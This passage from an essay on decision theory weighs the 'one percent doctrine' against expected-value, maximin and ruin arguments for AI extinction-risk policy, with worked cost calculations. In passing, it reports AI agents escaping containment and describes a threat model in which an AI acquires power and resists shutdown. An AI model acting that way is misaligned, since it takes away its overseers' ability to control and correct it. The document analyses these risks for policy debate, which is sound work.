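A more direct way to find out whether an advocate is repeating the doctrine is to ask whether she would demand less if the chance of extinction were 1 percent instead of 20. If she wouldn't, the probability may matter to her argument only because it exceeds some threshold.

A sensible person can also make the same demand at both levels. For the owner of the $300,000 house, a $1,000 fire insurance policy is worth buying by expected value, counting only money, whenever the chance of a fire is above 1 in 300. She would therefore buy it at 1 percent and at 20 percent, without ignoring the probability. If the policy cost $5,000, it would be worth buying only above 1 in 60, so she would refuse it at 1 percent and buy it at 20 percent. An owner who followed the one percent doctrine would buy in all four cases.

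A critic should therefore also ask whether the advocate would want a higher probability before supporting a more burdensome measure. An advocate who weighs the danger against the measure's burdens will say yes, while one with a fixed threshold will require the same probability for any measure.

Most people who signed the 2023 statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war could probably have signed it whether they thought the chance was 20 percent or 1 percent. Their indifference to the exact number is a weak objection to them, because they asked for so little. Lennard calls international efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war "pitiful", and governments could match those efforts for AI without doing anything drastic. A small chance of extinction is enough to justify such a modest demand, just as a small chance of loss is enough to justify a cheap insurance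 policy.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does worse on the first question. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it if the danger turned out to be small. Press reports of Sanders's December speech don't mention any probability below Hinton's estimate at which he would accept weaker measures. The bill's pause on other advanced AI is more flexible because it is temporary. The charge of repeating the doctrine therefore fits the permanent ban much better than the rest of the bill.

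Even there, the sponsors' answer to the second question might show that they aren't following Cheney's rule. If they think less powerful AI could provide most of the medical breakthroughs Casar hopes for, they would see little loss in giving up superintelligence, and a 1 percent chance of extinction could be more than enough to justify doing so. They might want much stronger evidence before banning all AI research, which would mean giving up far more. Until they say how they would decide on that broader ban, their support for the narrower one is compatible with both Cheney's rule and an ordinary weighing of benefits and harms.

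### Ignoring a real danger

Defenders of the small-chance argument can reply that probability neglect can lead people to ignore risks as well as overreact to them. Sunstein himself says that people who neglect probability may treat some risks as nonexistent even though the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial. He describes insurance experiments in which people would pay little or nothing when the chance of a loss was below a certain level, and much more than the expected loss when the chance was above that level. In another study, 90 percent of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seatbelt.

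Memory also affects how people respond to risk. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and nobody can remember a human extinction. Sunstein adds that people who feel strongly positive about a product, such as alcohol or cigarettes, tend not to think about its risks, even when these are considerable. An investor excited about AI might make the same mistake. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe panic and passivity as opposite ends of a spectrum and think neither is welcome.

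If a government wants people to take a genuine danger more seriously, Sunstein advises it to draw attention to the worst-case scenario instead of statistics. An advocate who vividly describes the end of humanity may be following this advice. Whether she is right to do so depends on whether the danger is genuine, which a vivid description can't establish.

This answers the psychological half of the charge well, because critics can't show that AI advocates are overreacting by pointing to a bias that could just as easily make everyone else underreact. Stirling (2016), a researcher on the politics of technology, makes the related complaint that people who call precaution irrational often pay little attention to what a particular precaution consists of. A licensing requirement and a permanent ban are both precautions against superintelligence, and a critic may have good reasons to object to only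 one of them.

The reply is much weaker as a defence of demands that stay the same whatever the probability is. If the public wrongly treats a 1 percent chance of extinction as zero, treating it as certain is another error, and possibly a worse one. People who make either error need to look at the probability again. An advocate who has already considered it should be able to say what she would ask for if the chance were 1 percent, and what she would then be willing to give up.

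## The view that the AI argument weighs the chance and the doctrine did not

Defenders of the small-chance argument can reply that they multiply the chance of extinction by the harm and compare the result with the cost of a policy, whereas Cheney's rule leaves the chance out. Wagner (2015) made a similar argument about climate policy in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*. He quoted the doctrine and called it wrong because "One percent isn't certainty," but added that Cheney would have been just as wrong to say that one percent is basically zero.

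Wagner, then an economist at the Environmental Defense Fund, compared several dangers by how likely and how bad they were. An asteroid big enough to end civilization hits the Earth only once every 50 to 100 million years, but he thought it well worth spending $2 to $3 billion to test a way of deflecting one. He put the chance that unchecked emissions would eventually warm the planet by 6°C at about 10 percent, and he wanted a price on carbon. He doesn't discuss AI. Advocates of strict AI policy can use his defence only if they also multiply the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, and accept the result even when it weakens their case.

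### The formula

The calculation needs four quantities. Let p be the chance of the disaster and L the loss if it happens. Let e be the share of the danger that a policy would remove, and C everything the policy costs, including any harm it does. Someone who goes by expected value adopts the policy if

p × e × L > C

In the fire insurance example, p was one in a hundred, L was $300,000, and e was 1 because the insurance covered the whole loss, so the left side came to $3,000.

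A follower of the one percent doctrine replaces p with 1 once it reaches one percent. She then adopts the policy if

e × L > C

A policymaker who follows the doctrine treats a threat with probability p as certain, so she will accept costs up to 1/p times as high as expected value would justify. This error is largest at the doctrine's own threshold of 1 percent, where she will accept costs up to a hundred times as high. The ratio falls to ten when the chance is 10 percent and to two when it is 50 percent.

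This is a generous reading of the doctrine. An official who was sure that al-Qaeda would get a bomb would still want to know whether a response would work and whether it would do less harm than the bomb, but the sentence Suskind reports covers neither question.

Suppose that a nuclear attack by terrorists would do $1 trillion in harm, that the chance of one is 1 percent, and that a programme to track down stolen nuclear material would halve the danger. By expected value, the programme is worth up to $5 billion, which is 1 percent of half a trillion. Under the doctrine, which treats the 1 percent chance as a certainty, it is worth up to $500 billion. Spending $3 billion on the programme would be justified under either rule, but spending $100 billion would be justified only under the doctrine.

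### Putting a price on extinction

The same calculation for AI requires a money value for lives. American regulators use the value of a statistical life, which is the sum they assign to each expected death that a policy averts. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to reduce their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to avert one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

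Official figures are now somewhat higher. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives a central estimate of $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. If the value is $13 million and AI would kill all 340 million Americans, L is about $4,400 trillion, not counting people in other countries or future generations.

A policy that costs $300 billion and would remove a tenth of the danger breaks even if the chance of extinction is about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,500. If it would remove only a thousandth of the danger, the chance would have to be about 7 percent. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that how well a policy works can matter as much as how likely extinction is. Two people who agree that the chance is 1 percent could reasonably disagree about this policy if one thinks it would remove a tenth of the danger and the other thinks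 a thousandth.

L is about 150 times what the American economy produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks, and the EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. This is less of a problem in the calculation because L is always multiplied by a reduction in risk. Cutting a 1 percent danger by a tenth lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 1,000, which is worth $13,000 per person at the official rate. That reduction is still much larger than the one in the EPA's example, and people might pay less per unit of risk as the bill grows. But under the doctrine, the same policy would count as lowering everyone's risk by 1 in 10, which at the official rate is worth $1.3 million per person, more than most people have.

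Ability to pay is a problem even for small risks. The London Review of Books reviewer of Sunstein's book on worst cases objected that poor people would pay less to avoid a risk only because they have less money, so valuing lives by what people would pay makes poor people's lives seem worth less. A single national figure avoids some of that unfairness, but it doesn't help people in poorer countries, whose governments might reach a much lower figure for the same danger.

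Regulators can also decline to use such figures. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would no longer put a money value on some health harms from ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were too uncertain, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). Anyone who accepts that reasoning for air pollution would have to accept it for extinction too. But leaving a harm out of the calculation has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is the opposite of the doctrine's mistake and no easier to defend.

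### Two published calculations

The best-known calculation for governments, in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They consider only disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Spread evenly over the century, these risks total about 1.85 percent per decade. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

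Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction as follows:

1. A catastrophe of this kind would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
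3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may not come until the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

Most of these choices make the package look worse than it might be. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic, and that the benefits would then be over five times the costs. With the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits would be over twenty times the costs.

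The estimated reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, which seems fair, but they have no way to measure the reduction, and they say a full defence would need more space.

The calculation includes about $320 billion in itemized costs, of which at most $10 billion is for research on AI safety and governance. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this spending would be worthwhile even if it only made another pandemic like Covid-19 less likely. So their paper supports giving AI safety more money, but provides little support for a pause or a ban.

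On their cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, although a group of countries could sensibly share the cost. Someone who treated a catastrophe in the next decade as certain would value the measure at about 54 times as much, or $35 trillion, and would easily approve it.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI by itself. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and led Americans to give up nearly 4 percent of a year's output. He admits that few people think this was the ideal response. But he argues that if Americans gave up that much for Covid-19, they might be willing to spend a comparable amount on a danger from AI that many experts consider at least as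 large.

In his model, a society divides its income between consumption and making extinction less likely. It keeps spending on safety until another dollar would do more good as consumption. His main case assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time, half of which money could remove. It also assumes that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations. These are the best levels of spending in the main case and in some variations on it:

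| Assumptions | Share of output to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Main case, 1 percent chance | 15.8 percent |
| 2 percent chance | 23.2 percent |
| 0.5 percent chance | 8.3 percent |
| 0.1 percent chance | Nothing |
| 1 percent chance, but money could remove only a fifth of it | 5.9 percent |
| 1 percent chance, also valuing one future generation | 29.5 percent |

The main case would cost each American over $13,000 a year for a decade. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Jones said that even a 1 percent probability makes people willing to take actions that are "economically large and meaningful". In the model, the best response grows with the danger and shrinks when money is less able to reduce it, though his remark on its own could sound like Cheney.

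In Jones's model, even the first dollar isn't worth spending if the chance of extinction is below a certain threshold. Jones calculates this threshold rather than choosing it in advance. He approximates it as a third of a percent in the main case, and it would double if the money were half as effective. A follower of the one percent doctrine would keep the threshold at one percent however effective the money was.

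Jones's inputs are uncertain, so he ran the model ten million times with different values, letting the chance of extinction vary between zero and 2 percent. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent, but it was zero in a third of the runs. That average depends on the range he chose. For someone who thinks the chance of extinction is about 1 in 10,000, the best share would be zero. There are also no data on how much safety a trillion dollars would buy.

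Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. A ban would also give up the benefits of AI, a large cost that his calculation doesn't include. The published calculations therefore make a good case for spending much more on AI safety, if the chance of extinction is anywhere near 1 percent and money can reduce it. Advocates of a ban can use the same method, but they need a new calculation that counts the lost benefits.

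### Pascal's mugging

Reasoning by expected value can also lead to fanaticism. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. The man thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But however small the chance that the stranger is telling the truth, he can promise a benefit so large that the expected value of handing over the wallet exceeds the value of the wallet. Most people think it would be foolish to hand it over, so critics of the small-chance argument ask whether governments would make the same mistake by letting a small chance of extinction decide AI policy.

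Some arguments about extinction do invite comparison with the one percent doctrine. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the far future, often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Shulman and Thornley complain that this argument "overshoots", since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for a minuscule reduction in the risk. They think no democratic government could keep such a policy, so their own case relies on the interests of the present generation.

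Pascal's mugging works only if the mugger can raise the stakes without limit. Counting only people alive today rules this out, because the number of Americans AI could kill is limited. With L at $4,400 trillion, a policy that costs $300 billion is worth adopting only if its chance of preventing extinction is at least 1 in 15,000. If that chance were one in a billion, the policy would be worth about $4 million.

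In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer Bram Cohen applies the thought experiment to AI. He imagines a mugger who claims to be an alien in need of help. If people gave in to such claims, he writes, con artists would end up with most of the planet's resources. He would therefore ask for evidence, partly because anything he gave a fraud could no longer help a real alien. He then turns to people who claim that AI will *inevitably* bring about armageddon. Asking them for evidence is reasonable, but someone who thinks disaster is inevitable isn't asking anyone to act on a minute probability.

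Defenders of AI safety often reply that a chance of 1 or 10 percent is far larger than the mugger's, and that people routinely act on much smaller chances. Fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of engine failure, yet airlines still train their pilots to land with one engine. The chance that one vote decides a large election may also be below one in a million, and many people think voting is worthwhile because the result affects so many others. A policy that cuts a 1 percent danger by a tenth has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the disaster, which is well within the range that governments and airlines deal with every day.

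In the aviation examples, engineers have records of how often engines fail. Nobody has such records for extinction, and a made-up number could be wrong by a factor of thousands. For example, physicists have considered whether particle colliders could create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Wagner reports upper limits for this chance that range from 0.002 percent a year down to a ten-millionth of that. With L at $4,400 trillion, the expected loss to Americans ranges from about $90 billion a year to less than $9,000 a year. A government can't use expected value to decide what to do about colliders until someone narrows that range. Estimates for AI also vary widely, and whether evidence can narrow them is a separate question.

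An argument can also be a Pascal's mugging when the chance of disaster is high. Thornley (2026) illustrates this in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad.) In the paper's example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for a wallet, and says this can't be a Pascal's mugging because the chance of hell is 50 percent. But the chance that handing over the wallet would prevent hell is minute.

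In the formula, p is one half and e is almost zero. The relevant number is p × e, the chance that the action prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen. Advocates who answer every doubt about a policy by quoting Hinton's estimate make the same mistake as the stranger, because the estimate is not evidence of whether the policy would work.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that an individual's chance of averting disaster is high enough that working on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging. His reason is that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This isn't very convincing, since much the same is true of most people in America, and few of them have ever changed a president's mind.

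His case for governments is better. In the discussion under *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, he accepted that if the danger is high, it is fair to assume that the world or the American government could do something about it. Another participant pointed out that many small efforts can add up to a large reduction in the danger. If everyone refused to contribute because one contribution makes little difference, they would lose something they could easily have saved together.

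That answers the charge of mugging for governments in general, but not for every policy. Congress may well be able to reduce the danger from AI, but a particular ban might barely reduce it because developers would move abroad. A policy could even make disaster more likely, in which case e would be negative and no value of p could justify the policy.

### Many threats and one budget

A policy can be worth its cost in expected value when judged alone and still be a bad choice as part of a whole budget. If there were six independent threats like the one in Jones's main case, spending 15.8 percent of output on each would take about 95 percent of output, leaving people almost nothing to live on. Jones's figure makes sense for one threat because he assumes that people keep the rest of their income.

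The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily avert every catastrophe, even if the benefit of averting each one, considered alone, exceeds the cost. A government therefore has to consider the policies as a group.

Precautions can also reduce each other's value. Shulman and Thornley give an invented example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and such an outbreak has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization's future. The total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and better detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. In the same way, if strict licensing had already removed most of the danger from AI, adding a ban would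 reduce the danger by less.

These are difficulties in applying expected value, and a careful government can deal with them by comparing whole packages and spending where it prevents the most harm. Followers of the one percent doctrine can't make that comparison. The reviewer in the London Review of Books compared American homeland security to the mathematician John Nash, who saw threatening patterns everywhere during his illness and had "no way of ordering priorities".

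Under the doctrine, a government's duties would also depend on how its analysts grouped the dangers. Suppose that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, made up of four separate routes with a chance of half a percent each. Reported as one danger, this would set off the full response, but reported as four, it would set off none, because each falls below 1 percent. Splitting up time has the same effect, since a danger of 1 percent per decade is only about 0.1 percent per year. Grouping doesn't change an expected value calculation, because the four smaller expected losses add up to the same total.

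### Research funding and bans

For cheap measures against AI risk, the two rules will usually lead to the same decision as long as the chance of extinction is at least 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley, for example, allow $10 billion for AI safety and governance. With L at $4,400 trillion and a 1 percent chance of extinction, that money would be well spent if it reduced the danger by just 1 part in 4,400. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argues that "high-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research". He asks whether philosophers who dismiss the danger think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it isn't, and finds both positions unreasonable. A critic could instead argue that research wouldn't reduce the danger by even 1 part in 4,400, but it would be hard to be confident of that.

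The rules give different answers more often when a policy is expensive or ineffective. These are their verdicts on the policy that costs $300 billion:

| Chance of extinction | Share of danger removed | Expected benefit | Expected value | One percent doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | A tenth | $440 billion | Adopt | No demand to act |
| 1 percent | A tenth | $4.4 trillion | Adopt | Adopt |
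| 1 percent | A thousandth | $44 billion | Reject | Adopt |
| 10 percent | A thousandth | $440 billion | Adopt | Adopt |

The person who multiplies is the more cautious of the two in the first row, as with fire insurance. She is less cautious in the third row because the policy does too little to be worth the money.

A ban on superintelligence could cost far more than $300 billion if it meant giving up new medicines and economic growth. Suppose it would cost Americans $20 trillion and remove a tenth of the danger. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the lower end of Hinton's estimate, the expected benefit is $44 trillion and the ban is worth it. If the chance is 1 percent, the benefit is $4.4 trillion and the ban is not worth it. A follower of the doctrine would value the ban at $440 trillion in both cases and support it. An advocate who defends the ban by expected value should therefore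 be willing to drop it if she comes to believe the chance is 1 percent, unless she also comes to believe the ban would work much better or cost much less.

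## The view that for extinction the worst case should decide

An advocate could argue that a ban on superintelligence is as right at a 1 percent chance of extinction as at 10 percent, because no benefit could make up for the loss of everyone. The forum commenter who applied Cheney's rule to AI held roughly this view. Several philosophers and risk theorists have worked out more careful versions, in which the worst case should decide a choice only when it is terrible enough and other conditions hold.

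### Cheney's rule and the climate

Cheney's rule had already found a use outside terrorism long before the current argument about AI. In December 2009 the columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that he was for "doing the Cheney thing on climate", in a *New York Times* column that also ran as Cayman Compass' *Going Cheney on climate* (2009). His argument goes like this:

1. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for many years, so its build-up is in practice irreversible.
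2. The build-up could cause catastrophic warming, and the chance of this is at least 1 percent. (Friedman thought it was a lot higher.)
3. When a problem is irreversible, potentially catastrophic and at least 1 percent likely, it makes sense to buy insurance.
4. Therefore America should build a clean-power economy.

This reasoning is much closer to the case for ordinary fire insurance than to Cheney's doctrine, although Friedman credits Cheney with it. A homeowner who insures against a 1 percent chance of fire isn't treating the fire as certain, since she leaves her furniture in the house.

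Friedman also considered what the insurance would cost if climate change turned out to be a hoax. Americans would pay higher energy prices for a while, but they would end up with cleaner air, a better trade balance and less dependence on oil dictators. A blog post that agreed with him, *The precautionary principle and climate change* (2009), went further and said that with so many added benefits "it really doesn't matter" whether man-made warming is real. If so, we can safely ignore the probability, because the policy would be worth having anyway. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence can also claim some side benefits, such as protecting jobs. But a ban might also prevent new medicines and economic growth, so they can't ignore the probability as easily.

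Cass Sunstein made the comparison with climate soon after Suskind's book appeared. He pointed out that Cheney seemed to be endorsing the same precautionary principle as environmentalists, and that Al Gore could be understood as applying it to climate change. A defender of Cheney could answer that a bomb goes off in an instant, whereas warming builds over decades and gives people time to adjust. An AI catastrophe could resemble either, depending on how quickly it happened.

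Sunstein compared terrorism and climate change at length in his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. According to a review in City Journal, he argued that Americans worry more about terrorism partly because they can picture September 11, while they have no similar event to remember for climate change. He did not accept Cheney's rule for either danger. He imagined a universal version that would forbid anything with a 1 percent chance of significant harm, and said it would probably lead to paralysis.

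### From Rio to catastrophe

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, an international agreement of 1992, says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures". This only stops governments from using doubt as an excuse, and they still have to ask whether a measure is cost-effective.

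Lambert's reply to Friedman, *Climate Change and the Non-Sensical Precautionary Principle* (2009), quoted a stronger version of the principle. Under this version, when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete. This wording contains no test of cost, and almost any new technology threatens somebody's health a little.

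Some versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophic dangers. Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst case when the possible outcomes are catastrophic. The abstract of *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* gives three grounds for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future, and officials sometimes face uncertainty, where they don't know a danger's probability, instead of risk, where they do.

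The arguments about undervalued losses and political delay are compatible with expected value, because they help officials apply it properly. Only the argument about uncertainty might justify leaving probability out. The argument about delay fits AI better than it fits the autumn of 2001. A strict AI law would impose costs on companies immediately, and voters might never notice the disaster it prevented. After September 11, American officials were under great pressure to act and had little to gain by waiting.

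In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed a separate principle for irreversible harms. He thinks regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For AI, this might mean licensing the largest data centres so that a government could shut them down if the danger grew. Licensing would cost much less than a ban, but it would help only if officials were warned early enough to act.

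### When maximin is reasonable

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the most careful defence of deciding by the worst case in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice, and added a fourth. According to Gardiner, it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if:

- the people deciding have no reliable probabilities;
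- they care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the alternatives could lead to outcomes they can't accept;
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Maximin is much less strange under these conditions. Nobody can calculate expected values without knowing the probabilities, and people give up little by being cautious when there is little to gain from the risk. Gardiner offered his principle as an account of the precaution that most people already find sensible, and he used climate change as an example. Whether the principle supports the doctrine or a ban on AI depends on whether the conditions hold in each case.

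**No reliable probabilities.** In November 2001 the CIA's analyst could say only that al-Qaeda probably did not have a nuclear weapon. No terrorist group had ever used one, so officials could not estimate the odds from past cases. But investigators could question the Pakistani scientists and learn more within weeks, so this ignorance was partly temporary. An official might also have been able to give a range, such as 0 to 5 percent, which is less precise than a single probability but still informative.

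AI may fit this condition better. Some informed people think extinction is the most likely outcome, others think the chance is negligible, and a government can't settle the matter by questioning a suspect, as it might in a terrorism case. But an advocate who relies on this disagreement can't also treat Hinton's 10 to 20 percent as a reliable probability. She can use his estimate only to show that a well-informed person takes the danger seriously.

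The one percent doctrine fits this condition badly, because it requires people to judge whether the chance has reached 1 percent, and Gardiner recommends maximin to people who can't judge that.

**Little to gain.** In 2001, how much Bush stood to gain by ignoring the reports depended on how he would otherwise have responded. He gave up almost nothing by sending Tenet to Pakistan, but he would have given up a great deal by going to war over the reports.

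This condition is the hardest to meet for AI. A ban on superintelligence would guarantee, at best, something like the present world with the AI it already has. Developers say AI could give people far more than that. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which would matter very much to a patient with an incurable cancer.

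An advocate might reply that developers exaggerate the benefits because they have a product to sell. That may be true, but dismissing the benefits completely would weaken her own case. Most arguments that AI could kill everyone assume that it will be far better than people at science and planning, and an AI with those abilities could probably also find new medicines. The climate case is easier to make, because coal's usefulness doesn't depend on the warming it causes, and other sources of energy can replace it.

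A better reply, already available to the ban's sponsors, is that less powerful AI could find most of the medicines. Another is that a pause might only postpone the benefits until somebody could show that the technology was safe. About 60 million people die each year, and those who die during a pause never receive the benefits, so the loss still isn't small for everyone. But the condition is at least plausible for a short pause, while for a permanent ban it holds only if weaker AI would do nearly as much good.

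**Unacceptable alternatives.** Both cases meet this condition, since few people would accept a nuclear explosion in New York or the extinction of humanity. The cautious option must also have a tolerable worst case, and critics of both the doctrine and AI bans argue that it doesn't.

**Realistic outcomes.** In 2001 the danger was plainly realistic in one sense, because a man from Pakistan's nuclear programme had met bin Laden. It was much less clear whether al-Qaeda could have built a bomb with his help. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so people have to use theory and the behaviour of weaker systems to judge how realistic an AI catastrophe is. The OpenAI agents that escaped containment in July 2026 showed that developers can lose control of an AI system for a time, but not that AI could kill everyone.

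Some philosophers doubt that careful people follow any such principle. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that it makes little sense to rank such practices as stronger or weaker. For example, a captain in fog may slow down, sound the horn and post a lookout without working out the worst possible outcome. In AI policy, this approach would favour testing, monitoring and gradual release over a single rule about extinction.

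### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument against maximin in a 1975 critique of Rawls. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that she would have to fly to. The worst outcome of flying is a fatal crash, so under maximin she must take the dull job, however safe the flight is. Harsanyi thought that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

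Gardiner has a good answer. The example doesn't meet his conditions, because airlines have excellent safety records, so the New Yorker knows roughly how likely a crash is, and she has a lot to gain from the better job. But this answer makes it harder to use maximin against AI. If Amodei is even partly right about the benefits, there is also a lot to gain from superintelligence, although nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction.

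Harsanyi recommended that people who have no statistics use their best estimates of the probabilities and go by expected value, with outcomes measured by how much they matter to people, not in money. His rule would often lead to the same choice as Gardiner's. If people have little to gain from a gamble and everything to lose, they should also refuse it under Harsanyi's rule, unless the chance of disaster is extremely small. Maximin therefore makes a difference mainly when that chance is extremely small, which is when it is least convincing.

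A defender could reply that Harsanyi asks for an estimate nobody can make well. If a best guess about extinction could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, a government that relies on it may have no more reason for its decision than one that looks at the worst case. This is a fair objection to false precision, but neither side can use such an unreliable estimate to show whether AI is safe enough.

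*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) takes a position between the two. It argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to not knowing the probabilities. It also shows how to modify such principles to give worst cases "more but not exclusive attention".

One simple way to do this is to square the chance that things go well. If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the chance of survival is 99 percent, and its square is 98.01 percent. A cautious person gives extinction the remaining 1.99 percent of the weight, about twice its probability. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, its weight is 19 percent.

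In the earlier example, a ban costs Americans $20 trillion and removes a tenth of the danger. At a 1 percent chance of extinction, the ban is worth $4.4 trillion by expected value and about $8.7 trillion with the extra weight, which is still much less than it costs. The cautious person would want the ban if the chance were above roughly 2.3 percent, while someone who goes by expected value would want it only above about 4.5 percent. The cautious person would still change her mind if the chance turned out to be small enough.

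### How plausible a disaster has to be

Maximin would forbid almost everything if unrealistic outcomes counted. A new vaccine could conceivably produce a germ that kills everyone, or a god could punish people for inventing it. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic rules out these cases, but it also means that somebody has to judge how plausible each disaster is.

If "realistic" means "likely enough to take seriously", then Gardiner's rule depends on probability after all. The worst case doesn't count below some level of likelihood, and above that level it decides the matter, however likely it is. The rule would then work like the one percent doctrine, but with no stated number and several further conditions.

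Gardiner's defenders could say that judging whether a danger is realistic is different from estimating its probability. An engineer can identify a way for a bridge to collapse, and check that each step is physically possible, before she knows how often it happens. People who worry about AI can likewise describe how a system might acquire power and resist being shut down, which is enough to separate the danger from pure fantasy. But a chain of possible steps can still be extremely unlikely, and a more detailed story usually seems more realistic even though each added step makes it less probable.

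Gardiner's further conditions still improve on Cheney's rule. An official who followed them would have to ask what she would give up by responding, which Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, doesn't require. She would also stop using the worst-case rule once she had a reliable probability.

### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) came closer to Cheney's wording in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, writing that people must consider "*any* genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable." They use "ruin" to mean a loss from which nobody can recover, such as a gambler losing his whole fortune or a species dying out. Nassim Taleb is best known for his work on rare, extreme events. In this paper, he and his coauthors argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

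One of their arguments is that if people go on taking a small risk of ruin forever, ruin is practically guaranteed. Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing ruin. Taking the risk once may seem reasonable, but then taking it again will seem just as reasonable. After 10,000 times the chance of ruin is about 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is more than 99 percent.

The mathematics is correct, and it shows why a developer can't dismiss the danger of new AI models by saying that each one adds only a little. If 50 models each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, the total chance would be nearly 5 percent. But ruin becomes inevitable only if people keep running the risk and it doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the first model had a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and better safety methods halved the chance for each later one, the total would never exceed 2 percent.

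The other argument is about infinite harm:

1. The harm of a disaster depends on how much it destroys and how long the destruction lasts.
2. Extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite.
3. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is still infinite.
4. The benefits of any action are finite, so they can never outweigh even a tiny chance of extinction.

This view has the same weakness as Pascal's mugging. If every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a 50 percent chance is no worse than a one in a billion chance. A government then can't choose between real AI policies, because all of them, including a ban, leave some chance of extinction.

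The two arguments also conflict. The harm of extinction is infinite only if humanity would otherwise have lasted forever. But the argument from repetition implies that a species facing even a small, constant risk of ruin will eventually die out. If the chance of extinction from asteroids and all other causes besides AI were one in a million each year, humanity could expect to last about a million more years, so extinction by AI would destroy an enormous but finite future.

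Taleb and colleagues limit their rule so that it doesn't forbid everything. They treat some risks as practically zero, arguing that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They also recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for dangers that stay local, and reserve their rule for dangers that can spread across the whole world. They consider the essential question to be whether global harm is possible, and think people can often answer it by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without computing a probability.

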